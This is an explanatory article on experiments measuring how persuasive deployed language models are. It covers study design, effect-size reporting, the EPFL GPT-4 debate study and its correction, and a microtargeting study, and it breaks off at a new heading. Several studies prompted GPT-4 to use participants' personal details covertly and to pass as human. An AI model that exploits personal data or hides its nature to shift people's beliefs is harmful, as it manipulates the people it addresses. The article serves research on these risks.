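# Independent measurements of the persuasive power of deployed language models, 2024–2025

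## How persuasion by a language model is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can write essays, answer questions and hold a conversation; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. In 2024 and 2025, researchers independent of the companies that make these models ran many experiments to measure how well the models persuade people, and two became famous. In one, a team led from EPFL, a Swiss university, had OpenAI's model GPT-4 debate people. In the other, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds and award a "delta" to comments that succeed. The Zurich experiment caused a scandal, and people still disagree about whether the problem was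 what the model could do or how the researchers tested it.

A measurement is independent if people outside the model's developer designed and ran the test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google published with its own Gemini 3 Pro model, does not meet that definition. A model is deployed if the public or paying developers could already use it when researchers tested it. Some of the largest experiments include both deployed models and models built for research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and open models that the team had trained further to make them more persuasive. The GPT-4o results describe a model already available to the public, while the results for the specially trained models show what a determined actor could build.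 In these studies, researchers write the instructions even for deployed models, and one instruction in the 2025 study was to be as persuasive as possible. The results therefore describe what a model can do when told to persuade, and only indirectly how it affects someone who asks for help with an unrelated task.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, assign each person at random to a persuader or to a control group, ask again, and compare the groups. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) used this design in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, with American adults in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as a public smoking ban, from 0 to 100. Some then read a supporting message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's earlier models, and others read one by a member of the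 public. The control group read a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. Everyone then rated the policy again.

The control group is there because people change their answers even when nobody argues with them. They have thought about the question for longer, or they picked a number carelessly the first time. If the control group moves from 50 to 51 while the readers of the model's message move from 50 to 55, the message gets credit for 4 points. Random assignment is what makes the subtraction legitimate: with enough people, chance alone makes the groups alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else that nobody thought to measure. In practice researchers fit an equation of the form

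final answer = a + b × (1 if persuaded, 0 if control) + c × starting answer

and report b. Including the starting answer makes the estimate more precise, since most of the difference between people's final answers comes from where they began.

Studies use different controls. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so that the effect of simply talking to a machine would not be mistaken for persuasion. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) did not ask respondents for their opinion on a topic before they read about it. Each respondent gave an opinion on four topics without reading an article and on two more after reading one, and the answers given without an article served as the control.

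Dropout can bias results even after randomization. If people who dislike hearing a case against their views quit halfway, those who stay look more persuadable than the original group was. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out, and in two of the four studies the dropout rate differed between groups. The model still had a lead when the researchers recalculated it with bounds that allow for the missing people. Researchers who measure many outcomes can also report only the most flattering one. To prevent this, they can preregister, which means publicly filing the design and analysis plan before collecting data. All the studies described so far in this paragraph and the previous two were preregistered.

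Politeness is harder to rule out. Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to see, and they answer the same question twice within 15 minutes. Asking again a month later helps, because few people will remember to be polite by then. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this, GPT-4o's immediate effect had shrunk by more than half, but the 36% to 42% that remained is a lot to attribute to politeness alone. Most studies never ask again, according to the literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024).

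Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. An experiment that pays people to sit through the argument has already secured their attention. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but it limits what anyone can infer about a campaign or a social media feed.

### One result, several numbers

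Suppose 200 people take part in an experiment about banning cars from a city centre. Half talk to a model that argues for the ban, and the other half form the control group. Afterwards, average agreement with the ban is 55 out of 100 among those who talked to the model and 50 in the control group. In both groups the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25. Everyone then gets the chance to sign a petition for the ban.

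| What the researchers count | Control group | Talked to the model | How they might report the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, 0 to 100 | 50 | 55 | 5 points |
| The same, in units of spread | – | – | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Share of people above 50 | 50% | 58% | 8 percentage points |
| Odds of being above 50 | 1.00 | 1.38 | odds ratio of 1.38 |
| Share who sign the petition | 20% | 22% | 2 percentage points |

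All five rows describe the same experiment. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who do not, so 58 against 42 gives 1.38, and 50 against 50 gives 1. A press release could truthfully report "38% higher odds of agreement", but many readers would take it to mean that 38% more people agreed, when the number rose by only 16%. The standardized figure can also mislead, because it depends on how varied the participants' opinions were. If their opinions had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5-point effect would have been 0.5 instead of 0.2.

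The petition row is treated separately because no conversion factor turns changes in opinion into actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to British adults about real petitions and then counted who signed with a name and email address. In their second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition's cause by 0.15 standard deviations. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in their first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). The instruction to supply facts about the issue did best on opinions and worst on signatures. However, all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing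 by between 16 and 24 points, and a correlation is hard to detect among values so close together. Still, we can't assume that a study measuring only agreement ranks persuaders by how well they get people to act.

Some studies ask readers how convincing a text seems instead of measuring whether their opinions change. Noels and colleagues classify such ratings as proxies, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind.

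Researchers who want to combine studies usually convert the results into standard deviations. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, did so for seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared models with human persuaders. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no clear average difference between the two. But about three quarters of the variation between the estimates was more than sampling chance would produce, probably because the studies measured such different things. These included ratings of vaccination messages written by GPT-3, support for policies on a 101-point scale, and the share of quiz-takers who picked the answer that Anthropic's model Claude had steered them towards. When the researchers tried to explain the variation by model,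 format and topic together, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that fitting five coefficients to twelve estimates may well lead to overfitting, which seems to explain that result. Whether models are more persuasive than humans seems too broad a question for a single average to answer.

### Reasons and tricks

These numbers don't measure how a model changed people's minds. A 5-point rise in agreement counts the same whether the model gave a good reason or invented a statistic. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways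 likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and does not include manipulation.

The broad use of "persuasion", which covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, suits the experiments better because a shift on an agreement scale doesn't show which of the two caused it. El-Sayed and her co-authors concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

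In the 2026 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to the participant's feeling that the other side had lied. A study of manipulation therefore has to examine the text of the conversations as well as the change in participants' beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google researchers, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much people's beliefs and choices then change (its efficacy).

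A related worry is that participants often don't know whether a machine is addressing them, because a label could change the effect that researchers want to measure. In one of the studies by Bai and colleagues, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it. But they had agreed to take part in a study. Goldstein and colleagues also told their respondents afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods.

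### Messages and conversations

A static message is a single text that participants read. In a conversation, the persuader replies to participants and can address each person's objections. Most early studies used static messages because experiments with them are easy to run.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a model persuaded people more than written messages did. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a gain of 41%; for GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.6 points, or 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on controversial issues in the United States and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The difference may lie in what the conversations contained. Those in the Hackenburg experiments averaged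 nine minutes and seven turns, and the models that made more checkable claims persuaded more. Because these conversations contained much more argument than a 200-word message, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the back-and-forth from the effect of the amount of material. A short chat that adds little material might well do no better than a page of text.

A static result for one model and a conversational result for another are weak evidence of which model is more persuasive.

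### Better than which humans?

A model beats a control group if it persuades people more than an irrelevant text or chat does, which most competent arguments can do. To beat a human baseline, it must persuade them more than human persuaders do on the same task. A study can only show this if it includes human persuaders, and the result depends heavily on who they are.

Studies most often compare the model with crowd workers, members of the public recruited through an online platform for a small fee. Crowd workers have no special skill and little reason to try. To motivate them, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid bonuses for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers have used professionals such as political consultants and fundraisers. Goldstein's team instead used real articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns,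 including their typos, as the baseline.

The choice of human comparison group can change whether a model appears more persuasive than people. A 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave several groups the same persuasion task, on the same ten British policy issues and against the same control. Ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament among crowd workers by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, or 9.7 after coaching. A model that moved opinion by 7 points would be more persuasive than the ordinary crowd workers, about as persuasive as the canvassers, and less persuasive than the debaters. The medium matters too, since all of these people had to type to strangers, and someone who is persuasive on a doorstep may be less so in writing.

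Summaries of the literature tend to leave out which people the models were compared with. Noels and colleagues, for example, mark a study in their survey as showing superhuman persuasion if at least one of its systems beat its human persuaders, whoever they were. That is reasonable for a table, but a count of such studies is weak evidence that models are generally more persuasive than people.

Before 2024, the evidence came mostly from static messages by GPT-3 and its close relatives, and it suggested that these models were about as persuasive as unskilled writers. In the 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, the models' messages moved support by about 2 to 4 points on the 101-point scale, and messages by lay people did about as well. Goldstein and colleagues, who ran their survey in December 2021, found that 24.4% of respondents agreed with a propaganda claim without reading an article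 about it, compared with 43.5% after reading an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% after reading the original propaganda article. This effect looks far larger than Bai's partly because Goldstein measured the share of people who agreed, while Bai measured movement on a scale.

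## GPT-4 against human debaters

In the early experiments, people read a text by GPT-3 and could not argue back. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had participants debate either GPT-4 or another human live. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few personal details about the participant. The researchers, who work at EPFL, Princeton and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, released a preprint in March 2024, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final article in May 2025.

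The EPFL debate study became famous for reporting that GPT-4, given personal details, was more persuasive than humans "64.4% of the time", a figure that several news outlets misunderstood. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a different result, and the study no longer establishes that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 adults in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each person debated once and earned $3.15 for about 16 minutes. The researchers varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had the participant's personal details, and how strongly people tend to feel about the topic (low, medium or high). Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Of these, 300 were between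 two participants and 300 were between a participant and GPT-4.

Participants first filled in a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website paired each waiting participant with an opponent and randomly assigned a topic and sides. Before learning which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and the researchers then told them the answer.

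The researchers chose topics by collecting 60 questions and having 60 US residents rate them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. They dropped the ten questions with the most lopsided answers, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of ten by how far, on average, the raters' answers were from the neutral midpoint.

The preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) contains the full instructions for GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 (a version from June 2023) to pretend it was in an online debate and to write only one or two sentences per stage. For the personalized debates, they listed six characteristics of the participant, with "(important!)" next to political orientation, and told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments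 more convincing, without mentioning the characteristics or revealing that it knew them. In the personalized debates between humans, one debater saw the same six characteristics of the other.

Because the researchers assigned sides at random, they had to convert the ratings before they could compare people. They turned each rating into agreement with the opponent's side:

agreement with opponent = 6 − rating, if the participant argued for the proposition

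agreement with opponent = rating, if the participant argued against it

Suppose a participant has to argue that the penny should stay in circulation. She rated her agreement with that proposition 4 before the debate and 2 after it. Her agreement with her opponent, who argues for abolishing the penny, has therefore risen from 2 to 4.

They then fitted a model of the odds that a participant's final agreement lies above a given point on the scale. Slightly simplified, it has the form

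log [ P(final agreement > a) / P(final agreement ≤ a) ] = c + d × starting agreement + β

for each cut-off a = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers c and d can differ from one cut-off to the next, but β, the effect of the type of opponent, is the same for all four. Raising e to the power of β gives an odds ratio. An ordinary linear regression would be easier to read, but it assumes that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree", and nobody knows whether it is.

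### What the researchers found

The comparison group is people who debated a human without personal details. The P value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
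| Human | comparison group | – | – |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-4 with personal details clearly did better than the comparison group. The odds ratio was 1.812, with an interval from 1.26 to 2.61, so the advantage could be anywhere from modest to very large. The number of people who agree rises by less than the odds do, for example from 40 out of 100 to about 55.

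The other two results are not significant. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal details as "on par" with humans, which is a bit stronger than the data allow. The interval runs from 16% worse to 77% better, so it includes both parity and an advantage almost as large as the widely reported one.

The 81.2% is a relative figure, and most people did not move towards their opponent. On average, participants in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details ended up closer to the side they had argued for, even though the website had picked that side at random. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues reported that people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while people who debated GPT-4 with personal details moved 0.14 points towards it. The preprint had only 820 participants, but the missing debates were all between humans with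 personal details, so these two averages are complete. The difference between them is 0.36 points, the same as in the final article's linear regression (interval 0.12 to 0.60).

The researchers suspect that people persuaded themselves, since each wrote an argument for their own side before reading anything by the opponent. If so, roughly 60% of GPT-4's advantage (0.22 of the 0.36 points) came from cancelling out the effect of people's own arguments, and only the remaining 0.14 was movement towards GPT-4's side. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.18, so with 150 people that 0.14 average has a standard error of about 0.1, and its 95% interval includes zero. The study shows quite clearly that people ended up closer to personalized GPT-4 than to a human opponent, but much less clearly that GPT-4 moved them from where they had started. A control group that wrote arguments without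 an opponent would have helped, but the study didn't have one.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

Take one person who debated GPT-4 with personal details and another who debated a human, and see which of them ended up agreeing more with their opponent. If the odds that it's the first person are 1.812 to 1, the probability is

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

The 64.4% comes from this calculation, which leaves out pairs in which the two people ended up with the same level of agreement. Salvi and colleagues therefore add the condition that the two opponents "were not equally persuasive".

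Ties can make up a large share of the pairs. In a simplified example, suppose that people can only agree or disagree with their opponent at the end, and that 40% of those who debated a human agree. With an odds ratio of 1.812, 54.7% of those who debated GPT-4 agree. In 1,000 random pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees in about 328, only the person who debated a human agrees in about 181, and the other 491 are ties. GPT-4 does better in 64.4% of the 509 pairs that aren't tied, but in only about a third of all pairs.

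The conversion from odds ratio to share is exact when there are two possible outcomes, but it gives a slightly high figure on a five-point scale. For example, if the answers of the people who debated a human were spread evenly over the five options, the share would be about 62%. The uncertainty in the odds ratio matters more, because applying the same formula to both ends of the interval gives 56% and 72%.

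The 64.4% figure is not the share of debates GPT-4 won, since nobody judged a winner and GPT-4 and the human persuader never argued with the same person. It is also not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed. Nor does it mean that GPT-4 was 64.4% more persuasive than humans, because people who debated humans moved away from their opponents' positions on average, which leaves no positive human effect to use as a baseline.

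The last of these misreadings may have started with the journal's publisher. Springer Nature's press release, posted on the science news site Scimex as *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, first states that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time" but later describes it as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* and PCtipp's *KIs sind deutlich überzeugender als Menschen*, an article for Swiss readers, both used the second version, and Gizmodo added that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates". Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, wrote that AI wins 64% of online arguments and misreported the 81% rise in the odds as "81% more likely to shift opinions".

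The first author, Francesco Salvi, was not always careful either. He told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, that GPT-4 was more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time" and called this "a landslide", without mentioning the ties. The quotation in Dolan's title is also Salvi's. "Superhuman" here means more persuasive than other participants, who were paid $3.15, and most readers probably did not understand it that way.

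### The correction

Until September 2026, the article also claimed that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim on 3 September because of a calculation error. With the correct comparison group, the odds were 48.7% higher with personal details (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The correction doesn't affect the 81.2% and 64.4% figures, which compare GPT-4 with humans.

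The correction matters because this was the only comparison that isolated the effect of personal details on GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 beat humans with personal details but not without them, which doesn't prove that the details made the difference, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the two barely differ. The two versions of GPT-4 should be compared with each other. Dividing their odds ratios (1.812 by 1.219) gives 1.49, which matches the corrected estimate. The uncertainty around it is large because each version had only 150 debates.

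In the corrected article, the researchers say that the result probably missed significance because of limited statistical power, meaning that the sample was too small to detect the effect reliably. The sample was certainly small. If the true effect were exactly 48.7%, a study of this size would find it significant only about 45% of the time, and it would take something like 350 debates per version, instead of 150, to raise that to 80%. However, this explanation assumes that there is an effect to detect. The data would look much the same if the personal details had a small effect, and no effect at all is only just inside the interval. My best guess from the corrected numbers alone would be that

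 the personal details helped somewhat, but a bet on that would not be a safe one.

The change from P = 0.04 to P = 0.07 is small, and 0.04 was already weak evidence that didn't justify complete trust before September 2026. But the claim had circulated since the 2024 preprint, which reported the same P = 0.04, and both the preprint and the journal article said that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the plain version. TechRadar's 2026 Spanish-language column *Le pedí a ChatGPT que me hiciera cambiar de opinión* reported that personalized AI messages were more persuasive 64% of the time than either human-written messages or non-personalized AI answers. The column therefore applied the 64% figure to the comparison with non-personalized AI, which the researchers withdrew.

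The corrected article still states that GPT-4 used personal information "more effectively than humans". GPT-4 with personal details did far better than humans with personal details, but it may be the better debater with or without them. To test this claim, the researchers would have to compare how the details changed the odds for GPT-4 (up 48.7%) and for humans (down 15.7%). The article doesn't report such a test. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.05, so this claim is also borderline.

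It's also unclear how GPT-4 used the information. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote more analytically than humans, who used more personal pronouns and told more stories. They found no meaningful difference in GPT-4's style when it had personal details and when it didn't, and they suspect that the details changed which arguments it picked. Salvi gave Dolan the example of a debate about a universal basic income, where GPT-4 told Republicans that the policy would boost growth and innovation and told Democrats that it would reduce inequality. This is a plausible way for personalization to work, but a few examples don't show that it changed more minds. Larger experiments have since tested personalization directly.

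### Do strong opinions protect people?

GPT-4's advantage looked weaker on topics about which people feel strongly. On these topics, the odds ratio for GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent was 1.64 (interval 0.85 to 3.16, P = 0.14), which was not statistically significant. The effect was significant in the two groups of topics on which opinions were weaker.

This is weak evidence. Each group has only 50 debates per type of opponent, and an odds ratio of 1.64 is not far from the overall 1.81. The researchers also report that the effect was significant in all three groups in their preregistered analysis, which had nine combinations because they had not yet firmly planned the human debates with personal details.

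The groups are also odd. In the preprint's list, the low-strength group includes whether abortion and the death penalty should be legal, and the high-strength group includes school uniforms and whether arts education is as important as maths. Salvi and colleagues measured strength as the average distance from a neutral answer among only 20 raters per question. They note that the groups correlated very poorly with how strongly the actual participants felt. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people resist AI persuasion on the issues they care about most.

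The article's statement that GPT-4 outperformed humans on average "across every topic and demographic" deserves some caution, because there were only five debates on each topic for each type of opponent.

### Most people knew that it was an AI

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI, even though the researchers had told them to focus on persuading, not on spotting machines. Participants who debated a human guessed correctly only 52% of the time, which is about chance.

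Participants who believed they were debating an AI agreed more with their opponent afterwards (odds up 37.4%, P = 0.03). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede a point when they don't think they are losing to a human, or that they may have read a strong argument and concluded that an AI wrote it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomize what participants believed about their opponent.

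If people concede more easily to a machine, GPT-4's advantage might shrink when it passes as human, which is what worries people most about covert campaigns. The researchers checked this by adding participants' guesses about whether their opponent was human to the statistical model, and the effect of GPT-4 with personal details fell only from 81.2% to 70.2% (interval 17.8% to 146.0%). They conclude that the effect has more to do with GPT-4's ability to make better arguments. The check is reassuring but not conclusive, because participants guessed after the debate. The opponent's persuasiveness may have influenced their guesses, and controlling for such guesses can bias the estimate in either direction. A cleaner test would tell a random half of the participants at the start whom they are facing, and the researchers propose something similar as future work.

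### Was it a fair contest?

One objection is that the website assigned sides at random, so many of the human debaters didn't believe what they were arguing. GPT-4 can argue either side with equal fluency, but a supporter of school uniforms who has four minutes to argue against them may do it badly.

Salvi and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4's advantage came from human opponents arguing for positions they didn't hold. They added the opponent's own opinion to the statistical model and found that it had no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also repeated the analysis using only opponents whose assigned side matched what they already believed. GPT-4's advantage should have shrunk if insincerity had held the humans back, but it grew to 122.8%. Because few debates were left, the interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, so this check only narrowly rules out that the advantage disappears against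 sincere opponents, and it can't show that the advantage stays the same size. The researchers say the sample is too small to settle the matter.

Assigning sides at random causes a second problem, this time with the people being persuaded. Some participants already agreed with their opponent before the debate and spent ten minutes arguing against their own view, so agreeing with the opponent afterward didn't mean they had changed their minds. This doesn't bias the comparison between GPT-4 and humans, because the statistical model accounts for starting opinions, but it does make the experiment less like real persuasion, where a campaigner tries to win over people who disagree. The researchers would like future studies to pair people who actually disagree.

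Time pressure probably hurt the humans. They had three or four minutes per stage to read, think and type, and those with personal details also had to decide how to use them. Salvi told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor an argument on the fly. That may be true, but a few minutes with six facts about a stranger is a poor test of how well people can use personal information. Political campaigns, which have weeks to prepare a message for a particular group, would be a better test.

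GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers limited it to one or two sentences per stage, while the humans wrote longer texts. This probably made a difference. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that expert persuaders could tie with newer models after coaching, but only when the models were held to human speed and message length. Without the limit, GPT-4 might have done better, though it would also have been easier to recognize as an AI.

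The humans' motivation is harder to defend, because Prolific paid them the same amount for completing the debate whether or not they convinced anyone. The researchers banned AI tools, excluded 20 debates in which someone seemed to have used one or copied text, and excluded another 13 with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers. They then recruited replacements. They knew each debate's condition when they analysed the data, so unconscious bias could have affected these decisions, but it would take a lot of bias in 33 exclusions to produce the main result. The weak human baseline is a bigger limitation, and the researchers suggest adding competitive debaters and campaign professionals.

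Salvi and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and not a realistic evaluation of how persuasive language models are "in the wild". Their participants were anonymous, knew that they were in an experiment and followed a fixed debate format. Only 4.8% of them were 65 or older. It is still disputed whether results like this carry over to everyday life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that they haven't.

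Outside experts raised some of the same points when the article came out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada pointed to the restricted setting and the unrepresentative sample, and doubted that a real-world persuader could easily find out someone's ethnicity or political affiliation. The researchers would probably reply that language models can infer such details from what people post online, as several studies they cite have found. But inferred details contain mistakes, and the experiment gave GPT-4 details that participants had reported themselves.

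Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School was less worried about the setting. He thought the results would apply in Spain as well, and he suggested that regulators might have to control algorithmic persuasion as they once regulated targeted advertising. His main argument was that GPT-4 can adapt its message to each person instantly and on a large scale. He was commenting in May 2025, before the correction, which weakened the evidence for the part about adapting to each person. The correction doesn't affect his point about scale, because a model that is only as persuasive as an average person and costs almost nothing to run could still matter a great deal.

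Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia wanted the experiment repeated with other models, such as Llama and Claude, and with a model that gathers its own information about the user during the conversation, which he regards as the usual situation. Having the model gather its own information would also be a harder test of personalization than this study, which gave GPT-4 six facts from a form and three short turns to use them.

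## Whether personal details make GPT-4's messages more persuasive

The EPFL study was too small to settle whether personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested this on 8,587 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They found that GPT-4's political messages changed opinions, but messages tailored to the reader changed them no more than generic ones.

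Political campaigns tried microtargeting long before language models. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used the Facebook data of 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election. Microtargeting works only if people respond differently to the same message. If an argument for sanctions moves young Democrats and old Republicans by the same amount, a campaign gains nothing by choosing who hears it. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier experiments in which messages persuaded very different people by similar amounts, and one by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting helped on some issues.

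### One message, with or without the reader's details

Participants were American adults recruited on Prolific, with a higher share of liberals and Democrats than the general population. Each reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers' web application then passed some of these to GPT-4, which wrote a message of about 200 words in real time. The message argued for one of four positions, on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Afterwards, participants answered five questions about the position.

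A random 64% of participants got a message that GPT-4 had tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 16% got a generic message by GPT-4, and 10% were a control group that read nothing. For the last 10%, the application gave GPT-4 false attributes, to test whether a match with the reader matters or whether any effect comes from the style of tailored writing. GPT-4 had instructions to use the attributes to choose its "arguments, tone, and style" without mentioning them, and to pass as human in every version.

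The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to real attributes | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

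On average, tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.23). That P value implies a 95% interval from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. This narrows the possibilities far more than the EPFL study did and makes a large average benefit unlikely, at least for this model, these instructions and these four issues.

On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. They were more persuasive only on privacy, and that difference was not statistically significant. None of the messages worked on renewable energy, probably because most participants already supported it.

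Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't help much either. Each additional one added 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and no single attribute worked better than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but age was the only one of the six traits examined that showed a difference, so this could be a fluke.

False attributes did cause harm. Messages tailored to the wrong person had only half the effect of generic ones (P = 0.02).

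### Why the details might not have helped

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The simplest is that the same arguments for a policy work best on nearly everyone. If so, errors about the audience should make little difference, but on NATO, messages with false attributes did 4.7 points worse than messages with real ones. On the other three issues, the gap between real and false attributes was not significant.

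Another possibility is that GPT-4 lacks accurate information about what particular groups of people think. The researchers cite an evaluation of nine language models, none of which accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 American demographic groups.

GPT-4 might also rely too heavily on a group's typical opinion. Developers train such models on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which can push a model towards the most common view in each group. A message for "a Democrat" may then address a stereotype, which could put off Democrats who don't fit it.

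The table also offers slight evidence that tailoring has a drawback. GPT-4 had only 200 words, so arguments chosen for one reader leave less room for arguments that work on most people. The tailored message did worst relative to the generic one on China, where the generic message was strongest. However, there are only four issues, and some of this pattern would appear by chance. If luck inflates the estimate for a generic message, the tailored message looks worse in comparison.

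### The dispute with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, warned in a letter against reading the result as proof that generative AI can't make personalized persuasion more effective. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's response, *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the critics argued mainly that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that the researchers had supplied "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics", so a null result was to be expected.

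Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point. Their data showed that readers barely noticed the tailoring. People who read a tailored message were only about 4 points more likely than those who read a generic one to say that it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. The experiment therefore tested weak personalization and can't show what strong personalization would do.

They call the second point puzzling. Decades of political science have linked party, race, age and gender to people's political attitudes and to the messages they respond to. Campaigns also have this information about voters, but they rarely have personality scores. The critics could reply that software can estimate personality from Facebook likes, posts and even card spending, as Matz and others have argued. But these estimates contain errors, and false attributes did the most damage in this experiment.

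Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in the original article that their findings might be a "lower bound" for what language models can do with microtargeting, and they repeat this in their reply. This is a sensible warning about future models and better instructions, but the bound is not very informative, since the measured benefit was zero or slightly negative and almost any future result would be higher. Better models may also write better generic messages, so the benefit of tailoring need not grow. The two sides hardly disagree about what the data show. Hackenburg and Margetts conclude in their reply that microtargeting with current models is not guaranteed to help and may need richer data and more complex methods.

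### Ads matched to personality

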